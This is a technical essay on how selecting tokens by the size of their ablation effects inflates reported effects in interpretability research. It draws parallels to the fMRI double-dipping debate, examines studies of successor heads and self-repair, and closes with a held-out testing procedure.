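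A researcher now keeps the 5% of tokens with the largest effects. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of the top fraction q is

m + s × φ(z)/q

where z is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve there. For the top 5%, z is 1.645 and φ(z) is 0.1031, so the average is 0.1 × 0.1031/0.05, or 0.206 nats.

| Share of tokens kept | Cut-off (nats) | Average effect on kept tokens (nats) |
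|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.080 |
| 5% | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| 1% | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| 0.1% | 0.309 | 0.337 |

The average also grows with the size of the search. If the researcher always keeps the top thousand tokens, the average for the same component is 0.206 nats in a search through 20,000 tokens and 0.337 nats in a search through a million.

An ordinary significance test does not reveal the problem. If the researcher keeps the 50 tokens with the largest effects out of 1,000, those effects lie close together just above the cut-off. The standard error of their average is then only about 0.005, which puts the average nearly 40 standard errors above zero. This result is misleading because the test assumes that the tokens were chosen independently of their effects.

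Adding a low-loss condition makes the result look more like the trigram result. If the selected tokens have an intact loss of about 0.2 nats, a rise of 0.206 nats is 103%. So a rise of over 100% on selected tokens is not by itself evidence that a component does anything systematic. Real ablation effects also tend to have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, because loss has no upper limit, and this makes the top few per cent even more extreme.

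### Regression to the mean

The result of measuring the same tokens again depends on the ablation method. Resample ablation takes its replacement values from randomly drawn text, so the measured effect on a token is its true effect (the average over all possible replacements) plus noise from the particular draw. Tokens reach the top 5% partly because their true effect is large and partly because the draw happened to inflate the measured effect. A new draw will not inflate the same tokens' effects again, so their average falls back towards the average of all tokens (regression to the mean).

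The size of the fall depends on r, the share of the variance in the measured effects that comes from true differences between tokens. For normally distributed effects, the expected result of the second measurement is

m + r × (average at selection − m)

where m is the mean over all tokens. If half the variance is noise, r is 0.5, and the selected average of 0.206 nats falls to 0.103.

Averaging over several replacements reduces the noise before selection. In the following table, the true effects and the noise from a single draw always each have a standard deviation of 0.071 nats.

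| Replacements averaged per token | Top 5%, when selected (nats) | Same tokens, measured again (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.147 | 0.145 |
| No randomness | 0.146 | 0.146 |

With enough replacements, the first measurement becomes accurate. But the component in the table still has a mean effect of zero on every kind of text, and its effect on the selected tokens still averages 0.146 nats.

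Regression to the mean also affects results that researchers report only if they are large enough, a problem known as the winner's curse. Ioannidis (2008), in *Why most discovered true associations are inflated*, argues that when a study is too small to detect an effect reliably and researchers report the effect only if it is statistically significant, the reported effect will on average be too large. For example, if the true effect is 0.1 nats, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a researcher reports only measurements above 0.165, the reported effects will average about 0.225 nats, more than twice the true effect. If the true effect is 0.5 nats, almost every measurement exceeds the threshold, so the average is about right.

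By the same reasoning, selection sometimes does little harm to an estimate. Quirke and colleagues also chose their neuron, from 229 that distinguished German from English well at some point in training. Most of these had no noticeable effect on the loss, and the researchers concentrated on the one with the largest effect. But its effect on German text is an average over very many tokens, so luck can have contributed little to the 10%.

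Their results over the course of training are harder to interpret. The model learned to predict the trigrams early, when ablating the neuron barely affected them, and the effect of the ablation then grew to over 100%. They probably chose the trigrams by the size of this effect in the fully trained model. If so, some of the growth would appear even if the neuron's overall importance never changed, because tokens with unusually large effects at one stage tend to have smaller ones at other stages. The average effect over all German text is better evidence because it didn't depend on the choice of trigrams. It rose from 0.4% to over 10% between the 20th and 100th saved versions of the model.

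Selecting tokens by their intact loss can cause a similar bias. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes a study that groups brain cells by how active they were before a treatment. The cells that began with low activity then seem to respond by becoming more active. In a language model, a given component is more likely to have happened to help on a token with an unusually low loss, so removing that component is more likely to raise the loss. For a single neuron this bias is probably small in nats, because losses vary between tokens far more than one neuron usually changes them.

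### When measuring again gives the same number

Zero ablation and mean ablation have no random element. With a fixed replacement value, the same model gives the same losses on the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. Someone could therefore object that there is no noise to select, so the 0.206 nats is the true average effect on those tokens.

The objection is right about the estimate. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) make the same point about brain recordings in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They say the results would not be distorted if only true effects determined the selection. They also distinguish distorted estimates from the selective reporting of accurate ones, and compare this to the difference between retouching photographs and choosing which to print.

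But even an accurate average over chosen tokens lacks a population, meaning a wider set of tokens to which the result applies. A claim about French applies to French sentences that nobody has ablated yet, and anyone who reads French can recognize them. The top 5% of tokens can be identified only by running the ablation. Suppose the random component's effects are fixed, so that every rerun on the same text gives 0.206 nats. On new text, its average effect is still zero on French, code and every other category that can be defined without running the ablation, so the 0.206 figure doesn't predict its effect on any of them.

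Defining the population as all tokens on which the ablation raises the loss by at least 0.164 nats does not connect the effect to a kind of text. The rule is definite, and on new text it would again select about 5% of tokens, with an average increase of 0.206 nats. But it identifies a token only after the ablation has shown the effect, and any component with the same spread of effects would give the same result. The average therefore describes how widely the effects are spread.

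Regression to the mean can also occur when the ablation is deterministic. The effect on "Dursley" in one sentence is fixed, but a claim about the word covers other sentences, where the effect will differ. A researcher who picks words because of one striking occurrence is partly selecting the sentences they appear in. If half the variance comes from the sentence, the chosen words' average effect falls from 0.206 to 0.103 at the next occurrence, as it did with random replacements. This is why the trigram test with random German tokens was worth running, although random strings of words are a poor substitute for real German sentences.

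Choosing a subset of tokens does not cause these problems by itself. The whitelist for induction heads, for instance, contains tokens chosen by comparing two simple predictors rather than by the effect of the ablation.

### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued at length about the same practice in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, in tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Researchers often used the same scans to find the voxels that responded most strongly to some condition and to report how strongly those voxels responded. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this double dipping. They found at least one such analysis in 42% of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong,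 since the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

To show how bad the problem could be, they took scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two tasks. They chose voxels using all the scans, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. After they stopped using the test scans to choose voxels, accuracy on the real data fell to about 75% for the type of object and to chance for the task. Splitting the scans for training and testing had not helped, because they had already used all of them to choose the voxels.

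Selection also distorts comparisons between conditions. In one simulation, a region had equal activity in conditions A and B and none in condition D. Noise was added, and voxels that responded more to A than to D were chosen. In 20 of 100 runs, the chosen voxels seemed to respond significantly more to A than to B, whereas a sound test would have given this result in about 5 runs.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they compare components. Suppose two components have independent random effects on the loss, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. On the 5% of tokens where ablating the first component raises the loss most, the average increase is 0.206 nats, while ablating the second doesn't change the average loss. The first component looks much more important only because the researcher chose the tokens where it matters most. Choosing tokens the same way for the second component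 would reverse the result.

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) looked at studies that correlated brain activity with traits such as proneness to anxiety. Many of the correlations were higher than the reliability of the measurements should have allowed. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had calculated them. In 28 of 53 articles, the researchers had used the same data to pick voxels that correlated with the trait and to calculate the correlation they reported for those voxels.

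They illustrated the error with the stock market. Over ten trading days, they correlated the temperature at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks and other securities in New York, then averaged the correlations that passed a high threshold. The average was −0.87, but it would be a poor basis for investing, because they had selected securities whose prices happened to correlate with the temperature during those ten days.

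Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that most of these studies had made a single valid search of the whole brain for correlations different from zero, and that the reported correlations only described what the search had found. They accepted that such correlations are biased, but put the bias at about 0.12. In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), Vul and colleagues answered that the bias varies from study to study and that only a new analysis could reveal it. They knew of one such analysis, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to 0.56 when the researchers used separate data. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 66% to 31%.

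Much of the dispute concerned corrections for multiple tests, which require stronger evidence from each voxel when researchers test many. Lindquist and Gelman (2009), in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, explain that these corrections limit false discoveries but do not remove the overstatement. For example, a stricter threshold for the random component that kept 1% of tokens instead of 5% would raise the average on the kept tokens from 0.206 to 0.267 nats.

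Lindquist and Gelman recommended a statistical model that pulls each estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the estimate is more uncertain. If half the variance in measured ablation effects is noise and the overall mean is zero, the model halves each estimate, so 0.206 becomes 0.103 without a second measurement. A deterministic ablation has no noise, so the method leaves 0.206 unchanged, and the chosen tokens still don't represent a defined population.

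By the following year, the two sides agreed on much. Five researchers with different views wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010), which concluded that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size. They disagreed about whether papers should ever present such estimates, but agreed that any paper presenting them needs an explicit warning. They all rejected the idea that researchers should explore their data less.

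### How far the comparison goes

In both brain imaging and ablation studies, researchers search a huge number of candidates, keep those with the largest values and report those same values. Kriegeskorte and colleagues expected less distortion when the chosen voxels have to form a solid region than when they can be scattered, because the requirement leaves less freedom to fit the noise. Individual tokens are chosen without such a requirement, so ablation studies may be more exposed to distortion in this respect.

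The comparison with neuroscience is weakest on noise. Brain scans vary from one to the next, so the neuroscientists worried mostly about exaggerated estimates and false discoveries. A mean ablation gives the same result every time it is run on the same text, so the more serious problem for such a study is selective reporting of accurate results, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues mentioned but set aside.

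A set of voxels also has a location, so researchers can specify it in advance, scan the same person again, and measure the same place. Measuring the 4,017th token of a document again adds nothing, because running the model again only repeats the old result. To draw conclusions about other text, a researcher needs a description that picks out new tokens. The German trigrams are more useful for this than a list of positions, since the same three tokens can occur in other documents, but they still do not represent German trigrams in general.

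New data are also much cheaper for language models. Thomas Nichols, one of the five researchers, objected that budgets were too small to scan one group of people to find an effect and a second group to measure its size. Ablation researchers can rarely make this objection, because running a small language model on another million tokens costs very little.

### What selected tokens are good for

Looking at the tokens where a component has the largest effect is a sensible way to find a hypothesis. Quirke and colleagues used such tokens to work out that neurons in late layers recognise the start of a common German sequence and predict how it continues, but only if the German neuron is active. The neuron would have had little effect on many tokens in a random sample of German text, which would have made the mechanism harder to see. McDougall and colleagues likewise examined the 5% of predictions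 that their copy-suppressing head affected most before they tested their explanation on all the text.

Selected tokens can also show that an effect exists somewhere. If a deterministic ablation raises the loss by 3 nats on a single token, that proves the ablation can do great damage, although the damage may come from the replacement value and not from missing information. With a random ablation, the researcher must account for the number of tokens searched. If the noise on each of a million tokens is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.071 nats, the chance that noise alone exceeds 0.38 nats on any of them is about 4%. Real noise may well have a longer tail, so it is safer to measure the top tokens again with new replacements.

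Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the same limit in brain imaging. A properly corrected search of the whole brain confirms that there is a patch of activity somewhere, but the exact set of voxels it outlines is a new hypothesis that needs to be tested on separate data. For an ablation study, that means testing the description on tokens chosen without using the component.

Researchers can also compare the selected tokens with the text they came from. In the earlier example, 900 of the top 1,000 tokens were German, although only a tenth of the text was. If the effects had nothing to do with language, about 100 would have been German. The difference is evidence that the effects are connected to language, because the researchers labelled the tokens as German without using the ablation.

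A high share of German tokens among the largest rises in loss still does not show that the component helps with German. Suppose the effects of ablating it average zero everywhere but vary more on German, with a standard deviation of 0.15 nats instead of 0.1. This could happen in a model that has seen little German and predicts it erratically. About 850 of the thousand largest rises would then be on German tokens, even though the ablation leaves the average loss on German unchanged. The thousand largest falls would include about as many German tokens, so a researcher who looks only at the largest rises would miss that the rises and falls cancel out.

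Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise researchers to run their whole analysis, including the selection step, on data that contain no effect. An ablation study can do something close to this by repeating the search on randomly chosen neurons and selecting the top tokens separately for each one. If the 189 most affected trigrams for these neurons also showed rises of over 100%, the figure for the German neuron would mean little. If the rises reached only 10%, the German neuron would stand out, but the result would still apply only to its most affected trigrams, not to German text as a whole.

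## Categories defined by what the component itself does

Researchers can choose tokens without looking at ablation effects and still let the component influence the choice. They might keep only the tokens where an attention head attends to a number, where a neuron is active, or where a head's direct effect is large. Ablation usually does more damage on these tokens. For example, zero-ablating a neuron that is already at zero changes nothing, so a category limited to tokens where the neuron is active leaves out many tokens where ablation has no effect. Two of McDougall and colleagues' three conditions for copy suppression were of this kind, because they referred to the head's own attention and output.

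Choosing tokens this way limits what one can infer about a kind of text from the average effect. It also does not guarantee that this average will be large, since a head can attend to a number without changing the prediction.

### Successor heads in ordinary text

A successor head is an attention head that turns an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters by passing single items through each head on its own and checking whether the output favoured the next item. This test shows what a head does when it attends to "Monday", but not how the model uses the head in ordinary text.

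To find that out, they took a random sample of 128 contexts (passages) from the Pile and examined one successor head in a Pythia model. They looked at two sets of predictions:

- Winning cases, in which the successor head matters more than any other attention head.
- Loss-reducing cases, in which the head lowers the loss on the correct next token.

They then sorted the cases into four behaviours:

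- Successorship: the next token is the successor of one of the tokens that the head attends to most.
- Copying: the next token is the same as one of those tokens.
- Greater-than: the next token comes later in a series than one of those tokens, as when a text mentions 1914 and then 1918.
- Acronyms: the next token belongs to an acronym and matches the head's single most attended token.

Successorship accounted for 38.2% of the reduced loss, and 28.7% fitted none of the four behaviours. If each case counts towards only one behaviour, the other three share the remaining 33.1%, so successorship is the largest of the four. The exact shares depend on the type of ablation, and an appendix gives them for other types.

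Gould and colleagues selected cases in which the head reduced the loss, so a positive average effect on them would prove nothing. But they also reported what kinds of cases these were, which the selection didn't determine. Successorship could have accounted for as little as 5% of the reduced loss. The share they found therefore shows that the head's behaviour with single items carries over to ordinary text, although most of its benefit comes from something else. The percentages cover only predictions that the head improves, so they don't show where it does harm.

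The attention conditions can misclassify individual cases. If a list continues from "3" to "4" while the head attends to an earlier "4", the case looks like copying. A common word can also count as copied because it happens to be among the most attended tokens. Applying the same conditions to predictions that the head does not improve would show how often the conditions hold by chance.

### Share and dependence

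The 38.2% measures how the head's benefit is divided among kinds of text. The abstract of the published version of *Successor Heads* makes a different claim, that successor heads are important for achieving a low loss "on examples involving succession". That claim concerns how much the model depends on the head when the next token is a successor.

Suppose an intact model correctly predicts 10,000 successor tokens in a text. Researchers ablate two hypothetical heads, one at a time, and count how many of those tokens the model then gets wrong.

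| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions lost, all tokens | 100 | 90,000 |
| Correct predictions lost, successor tokens | 80 | 9,000 |
| Share of the head's effect on successor tokens | 80% | 10% |
| Dependence of successor tokens on the head | 0.8% | 90% |

The share is the number of successor tokens lost without the head, divided by the number of all tokens lost without it. The dependence divides the same number by all the successor tokens that the intact model gets right. Head A does little except succession, but the model still gets most successor tokens right without it. Head B does many other things too, but the model would lose most of its correct successor tokens without it.

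A label that uses the head's attention can make these two quantities look alike. Suppose that head A attends to the previous item in the series at only 100 of the 10,000 successor tokens, including the 80 that the model loses. If a token counts as a successor only when the head attends to the previous item, the category has 100 members and the dependence appears to be 80%. This label excludes the other 9,900 successor tokens, which the model predicts correctly while the head attends elsewhere. Those tokens are the best evidence that the model can predict successors without the head.

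### Numbered lists and other sequences

Gould and colleagues came closer to measuring dependence in an appendix, where they tested the successor head on 64 prompts with numbered lists. Such lists can be recognised without looking at the head. It was the winning head on all 64 prompts. If the prompts were a random sample of numbered lists, this would give 95% confidence that the head wins on more than 95% of such lists.

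However, winning only ranks a head against other attention heads and doesn't measure how far the loss rises. Suppose the loss on the next number is 0.10 nats in the intact model, 0.15 without the successor head, and 0.14 without the next most important head. The successor head wins, but the model without it still gives the right number a probability of 86%, down from 90%. The experiment shows that no other single head matters as much for numbered lists, but the model may depend on the successor head only a little.

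Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a similar test in an 18-layer model. The researchers first scored heads by their weights, as Gould and colleagues had done. The best head turned about 80% of the items into their successors and the second best about 60%. A head with a high score might still contribute nothing in practice, because it might not attend to the items or its output might be too weak to matter, so the researchers also ran the model on whole sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and measured how much mean-ablating each head lowered the score of the correct successor. The three heads that scored highest by their weights ranked first, third and fifth by this measure. The heads in second and fourth place were in earlier layers and did not behave like successor heads on their own, though they may have supplied information to the later ones. Selecting heads by their own behaviour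 can therefore miss components that succession depends on.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, measured the loss of accuracy itself. Three models with about a billion active parameters predicted the next item in 118 sequences of five days, months, ordinals or numbers. In each model, Xu ablated the five heads with the strongest succession pattern, which is attention at the last item to that same item. As a control, Xu ablated five random heads from the same layers, and repeated this ten times.

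| Model | Accuracy, intact | Change without the chosen heads | Mean change without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38 points | −21 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −81 points | −58 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −2 points | −21 points |

In OLMoE, ablating the heads with the right attention pattern had almost no effect, while ablating the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 58 points. In OLMo, the chosen heads look essential, but all five are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads greatly reduces performance. Results for the random control also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 points in Pythia and OLMoE, so only a large difference from the control is meaningful.

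Selecting heads by their attention can even pick out heads that lower accuracy. In another of Xu's tests, the prompt named the cities where two people live, then asked where one of them lives. Xu selected the five Pythia heads that attended most to the position of the right city. Ablating them raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Most of these heads attended mainly to the first token of the prompt and only slightly to the city.

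*The Communication Map of a Transformer* also used attention patterns to identify induction heads. Ablating those heads in the larger GPT-2 models removed little of the gain from repeated text. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a group of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads removed 97.1% of the gain, while ablating the same number of the remaining heads removed 2.9%. Even a head that clearly attends to earlier repetitions may therefore be one of many that can produce the gain.

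### Where a component is active

A distinction like the one between share and dependence applies to activations. Researchers often describe a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder feature by looking at the tokens on which it is most active. If nearly all of these occur in text about watermelons, they call it a watermelon feature. This shows what proportion of the feature's strongest activations occur on watermelon text, but not what proportion of watermelon text activates the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) calls the second proportion sensitivity.

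In one experiment, researchers gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature was active, asked it for 10 new texts with the same properties, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They tested features of the small model Gemma 2 2B, leaving out rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

Of the 1,347 features that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, most were active on more than half of the new texts, but 82 were not, and 23 of those were active on at most a fifth. People who compared the texts without knowing their source rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of the texts that did activate it, so poor imitations cannot explain most of the failures.

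An ablation study that keeps only tokens where such a feature is active would miss these failures too. If a feature is active on a fifth of the sentences about watermelons, and ablating it raises the loss by 0.5 nats on those sentences and has no effect on the rest, the average increase over all sentences about watermelons is 0.1 nats. Limiting the category to active tokens would give 0.5 nats, even if the feature were active on only a hundredth of the sentences.

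The description may also depend on which text researchers search. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recounts that people interpreted the same directions in the language model BERT very differently when the examples that activated them most strongly came from different datasets. It treats descriptions based on such examples as hypotheses to test, since the examples show what occurs alongside an activation but not what causes it.

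### Self-repair and the top 2% of tokens

Direct effect can also determine which tokens researchers keep. McGrath and colleagues had found that later layers make up for some of the damage when researchers ablate a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

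self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's score when the head is ablated, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Both are the ablated value minus the intact value. If nothing else in the model changes in response, the two changes are equal and self-repair is zero.

Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation with unrelated text. The replacement output usually has a direct effect close to zero, so the change in direct effect is about −DE, where DE is the head's direct effect in the intact model. The definition then becomes

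self-repair ≈ DE + Δlogit

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

For most of their results, they kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect, or 20,000 tokens per head out of a million. They did this because large direct effects are rare, which fits the idea that each component is useful on only a few tokens, and because they wanted to measure the repair of the head's role in the model "rather than noise".

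The filter therefore selects tokens by a quantity that is itself a term in the measure. Averaging both sides over the selected tokens gives

mean self-repair ≈ mean DE + mean Δlogit

The filter makes the mean direct effect large but does not fix the change in score. If the mean direct effect on the selected tokens is 0.5, many outcomes are still possible:

| Mean change in score | Mean self-repair | Share of direct effect repaired |
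|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.1 | −20% |
| −0.5 | 0.0 | 0% |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | 120% |

A positive average on the top 2% of tokens is thus a real finding, because it could have been zero or negative. An average ablation effect over tokens chosen for large ablation effects, by contrast, has to be large. Rushing and Nanda also rank the tokens by the intact model's direct effect, which does not depend on the random replacement, so the replacement cannot distort the selection.

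Keeping only the tokens with the largest direct effects raises the average amount of self-repair, even if the model responds in the same way everywhere. If later components always restore 60% of a head's direct effect, self-repair is 0.3 where the direct effect is 0.5 and 0.006 where it is 0.01. The size of the direct effect also affects comparisons between heads. A head with a mean direct effect of 2.0 on its top tokens and 20% repair has a self-repair of 0.4, while a head with a mean of 0.5 and 60% repair has only 0.3, although the model restores a much larger share of the second head's effect.

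The filter also shows only one direction of the response. Suppose other components always cancel the effect of ablating a head, so the correct token's score never changes. Self-repair is then +0.5 on tokens where the head's direct effect is +0.5, and −0.5 where it is −0.5. If these values balance out, self-repair averages zero over all text but is large and positive over the top 2%. Both averages are correct, but neither alone shows that other components cancel the effect on every token.

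### What else the filter changes

The choice of tokens can change how strongly the model repairs a head, too. Rushing and Nanda found that the final rescaling of the vector, a step called LayerNorm, can produce self-repair on its own. Let S be the scaling factor in the intact model and S′ the factor after ablation. The model divides by this factor, so a smaller one makes the scores larger. For a head with no other components after it,

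Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where "logit" is the correct token's score in the intact model. Suppose that S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. If the correct token's score was 10, it changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so self-repair is 0.19. If the score was 2, it changes by 0.04 − 0.51 = −0.47, and self-repair is only 0.03.

In one head of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of the top 2% of tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda expected the filter to exaggerate this effect. Where one head strongly favours the right token, other components probably favour it too, so removing the head shortens the vector more. The right token's score is probably also higher there, which adds to the repair.

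They estimated that LayerNorm repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but warned against treating the figure as precise. They kept only the top 2% of tokens and capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100. Without these steps, the averages were too extreme to be meaningful, which can happen with any mean of ratios. With the cap, an average of 30% could mean that LayerNorm repairs 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it repairs more than the whole effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest.

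In another experiment, Rushing and Nanda selected tokens by self-repair itself, keeping the 2% on which the last MLP block did most to repair a certain head. On each token they picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair, which guarantees that the neuron shows a lot of repair. These neurons had usually been lowering the right token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. Part of this pattern comes from the selection, because a neuron's repair is its direct effect after ablation minus its direct effect before, and choosing the largest difference favours neurons with a low starting value. But if the two values were unrelated, the chosen neurons would tend to raise the score strongly after ablation. Most of them only lowered it less, so the selection alone does not explain the finding.

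### Self-repair without the filter

Rushing and Nanda checked the filter mainly by leaving it out. They resample-ablated each head of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model across a million tokens of the Pile, then plotted its average direct effect against the average change in the correct token's score. A head with no self-repair falls on the line where the score drops by the full direct effect, and a head with complete self-repair falls where the score does not change. Many heads lay between the two, including some in the last layer, where only the rescaling could have compensated for the ablation. They made the same plots for Llama-7B, GPT-2 Medium and a smaller Pythia model.

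Self-repair therefore occurs in ordinary text with or without the 2% filter. Rushing and Nanda also plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads, and the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token. For one head with large direct effects, the change in score showed no clear relation to the direct effect, which suggests that the model compensated almost completely for the head's removal. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even improved the correct token's score. They concluded that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads, could be right.

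Researchers can also study self-repair on a kind of text chosen without reference to the head's behavior. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They chose the heads on 1,000 such prompts, evaluated on another 2,000, and measured the gap between the two names' scores. To compare models, they estimated the result of removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 on that gap. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the gap ended slightly above its original value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it restored only about 0.12.

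Setting the direct effect to 0.5 in every model holds it constant, while the 2% filter only makes it large. Differences in repair between the models must then come from how the rest of the network responds. Using the same prompts for every model also rules out differences caused by testing one model's heads on easier text.

Self-repair, as defined, does not require other components to step in when a head fails, although the name suggests it. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. If ablating the first also stops the second, the score falls by only 0.3x and self-repair is 0.7x, although nothing has taken over the missing work. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of existing opposition explains self-repair in general. On a task in which models judge statements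 true or false, they weakened the signal from one or two key neurons step by step. The contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 worked against it. If later components switched on only when the signal was lost, their contributions should have stayed level and then jumped. This is good evidence for that task, but it does not settle how self-repair works in ordinary text.

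Direct effect is also a doubtful guide to where a head matters because later components may already be opposing the head's output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which six later heads together erase 90.7% of what one first-layer head writes. That head's direct effect is largest on the tokens where its output would help most if it were not erased. Direct effect can also miss tokens where a head matters, if the head works mainly through later components, as does the early head on which induction heads rely. Such a head may matter most on tokens where its direct effect is close to zero, and the top 2% would leave them out. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their results cover only the repair of direct effects.

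### Descriptions of a component

Labels based on a component's own behaviour are legitimate when the claim is about the component. Gould and colleagues can say that successorship accounts for 38.2% of their head's benefit in a sample of the Pile, because the sample is random and the attention conditions are part of their definition of the head's successorship. Rushing and Nanda can say how much the model compensates for an ablated head on the tokens where that head most favours the right answer. Other researchers can apply the same labelling rules to new text and check whether the results are similar.

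Such a rule selects different tokens for different components, so the selected tokens are still not a category of data. The top 2% of tokens may be surnames for one head and closing brackets for another, so a difference between the heads' average effects could come from the heads or from the text. The rule may also select different tokens for the same head after further training, as happens with categories based on how much a model benefits from long context.

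Activations can define a category when they come from something other than the component under study. If researchers used Rathi and Radford's medical labels to study a neuron in a different model, the labels would stay the same whether or not that neuron responded to a medical word.

Researchers can also use a component's behaviour to divide a category they have already defined by the text. In the invented example, they could start with all 10,000 successor tokens and split them by whether head A attends to the previous item. Ablating the head stops the model from correctly predicting 80 of the 100 tokens where the head attends to that item, and none of the other 9,900. Reporting both groups shows that the head matters a great deal when it attends to the series, but that the model almost always continues a series without it.

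## Testing the claim on tokens chosen without the component

Researchers can use the largest ablation effects to form a hypothesis about a kind of text, but they need to test it on tokens from different text, chosen without using the component.

### The procedure

1. Divide the text by document into a search part and a held-out part.
2. Ablate the component on the search part, rank the tokens by ablation effect, and read those with the largest rises and falls in loss.
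3. Write a rule that selects the tokens the hypothesis is about. Another researcher should be able to apply it without running the ablation and without looking at the component's activations, attention or direct effect.
4. Fix the rule, the ablation method and the figures to report.
5. Run the ablation on the held-out part. Report the average effect on the tokens that the rule selects, the average effect elsewhere, and the rule's share of the total effect.

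The search part and the held-out part must not share documents. If an article mentions an unusual name ten times and five of the mentions fall in each part, the held-out part only repeats the evidence behind the hypothesis. With mean ablation, the average that replaces the component's output should also come from the search part.

Researchers can revise the rule as often as they like in step 3, because results on the search part do not count as evidence. Some of the studies described earlier carried out part of this procedure. Gould and colleagues tested a successor head on numbered lists, and McDougall and colleagues tested their account of copy suppression on all the text.

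### The steps in numbers

Suppose that a researcher ablates an attention head on a search part of a million tokens. The thousand tokens with the largest effects have an average rise of 0.9 nats, and 700 of them are names that the document has already mentioned. The researcher writes a rule that selects every capitalised token that followed the same token earlier in the document, such as "Seuss" in the second "Dr. Seuss". The held-out part, also a million tokens, gives these results:

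| Held-out tokens | Number | Average effect (nats) | Total effect (nats) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the rule | 20,000 | 0.080 | 1,600 | 62% |
| All others | 980,000 | 0.001 | 980 | 38% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.00258 | 2,580 | 100% |

The rule covers 2% of the tokens and accounts for 62% of the damage. The 0.08 nats is less than a tenth of the 0.9 nats from the search because the rule selects every repeated name, including thousands that the model predicts well without the head. The 0.9 nats describes only the thousand tokens with the largest effects, so the difference doesn't mean that the hypothesis failed.

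The average and the share support different claims. If the average effect elsewhere were 0.01 nats instead of 0.001, the other tokens would contribute 9,800 nats and the rule's share would fall to 14%. The head would help with repeated names just as much as before, but most of its total effect would be on other tokens.

An average of 0.08 can still come from a few hundred tokens or a handful of documents, so the researcher should report how the effects are distributed and compute a confidence interval by resampling whole documents. Because the rule is target-based, only a context-based version would show whether the head does harm when the text continues differently.

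### A component with random effects

By contrast, the same steps give an average close to zero for the earlier component, whose effects were random with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. If a rule selects 20,000 held-out tokens without using the component, their average effect has a standard error of 0.1/√20,000, or 0.0007 nats, so it will lie between −0.0014 and 0.0014 nats in 95% of cases. This applies even if the rule comes from a pattern that a determined reader may see in the component's largest effects on the search part.

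The share has no stable value for such a component, because the total over a million tokens varies around zero with a standard deviation of 100 nats. The total on the selected tokens also varies around zero, with a standard deviation of 14 nats. If the selected tokens added up to 10 nats and the others to −5, the rule's share would be 200%.

Ablating some components raises the loss by the same amount on every token. If that amount were 0.003 nats, the average increase on repeated names would be reliably above zero, but the rule would account for only 2% of the total increase, because it selects 2% of tokens. The average therefore needs to be compared with zero, and the rule's share of the total increase with the proportion of tokens it selects.

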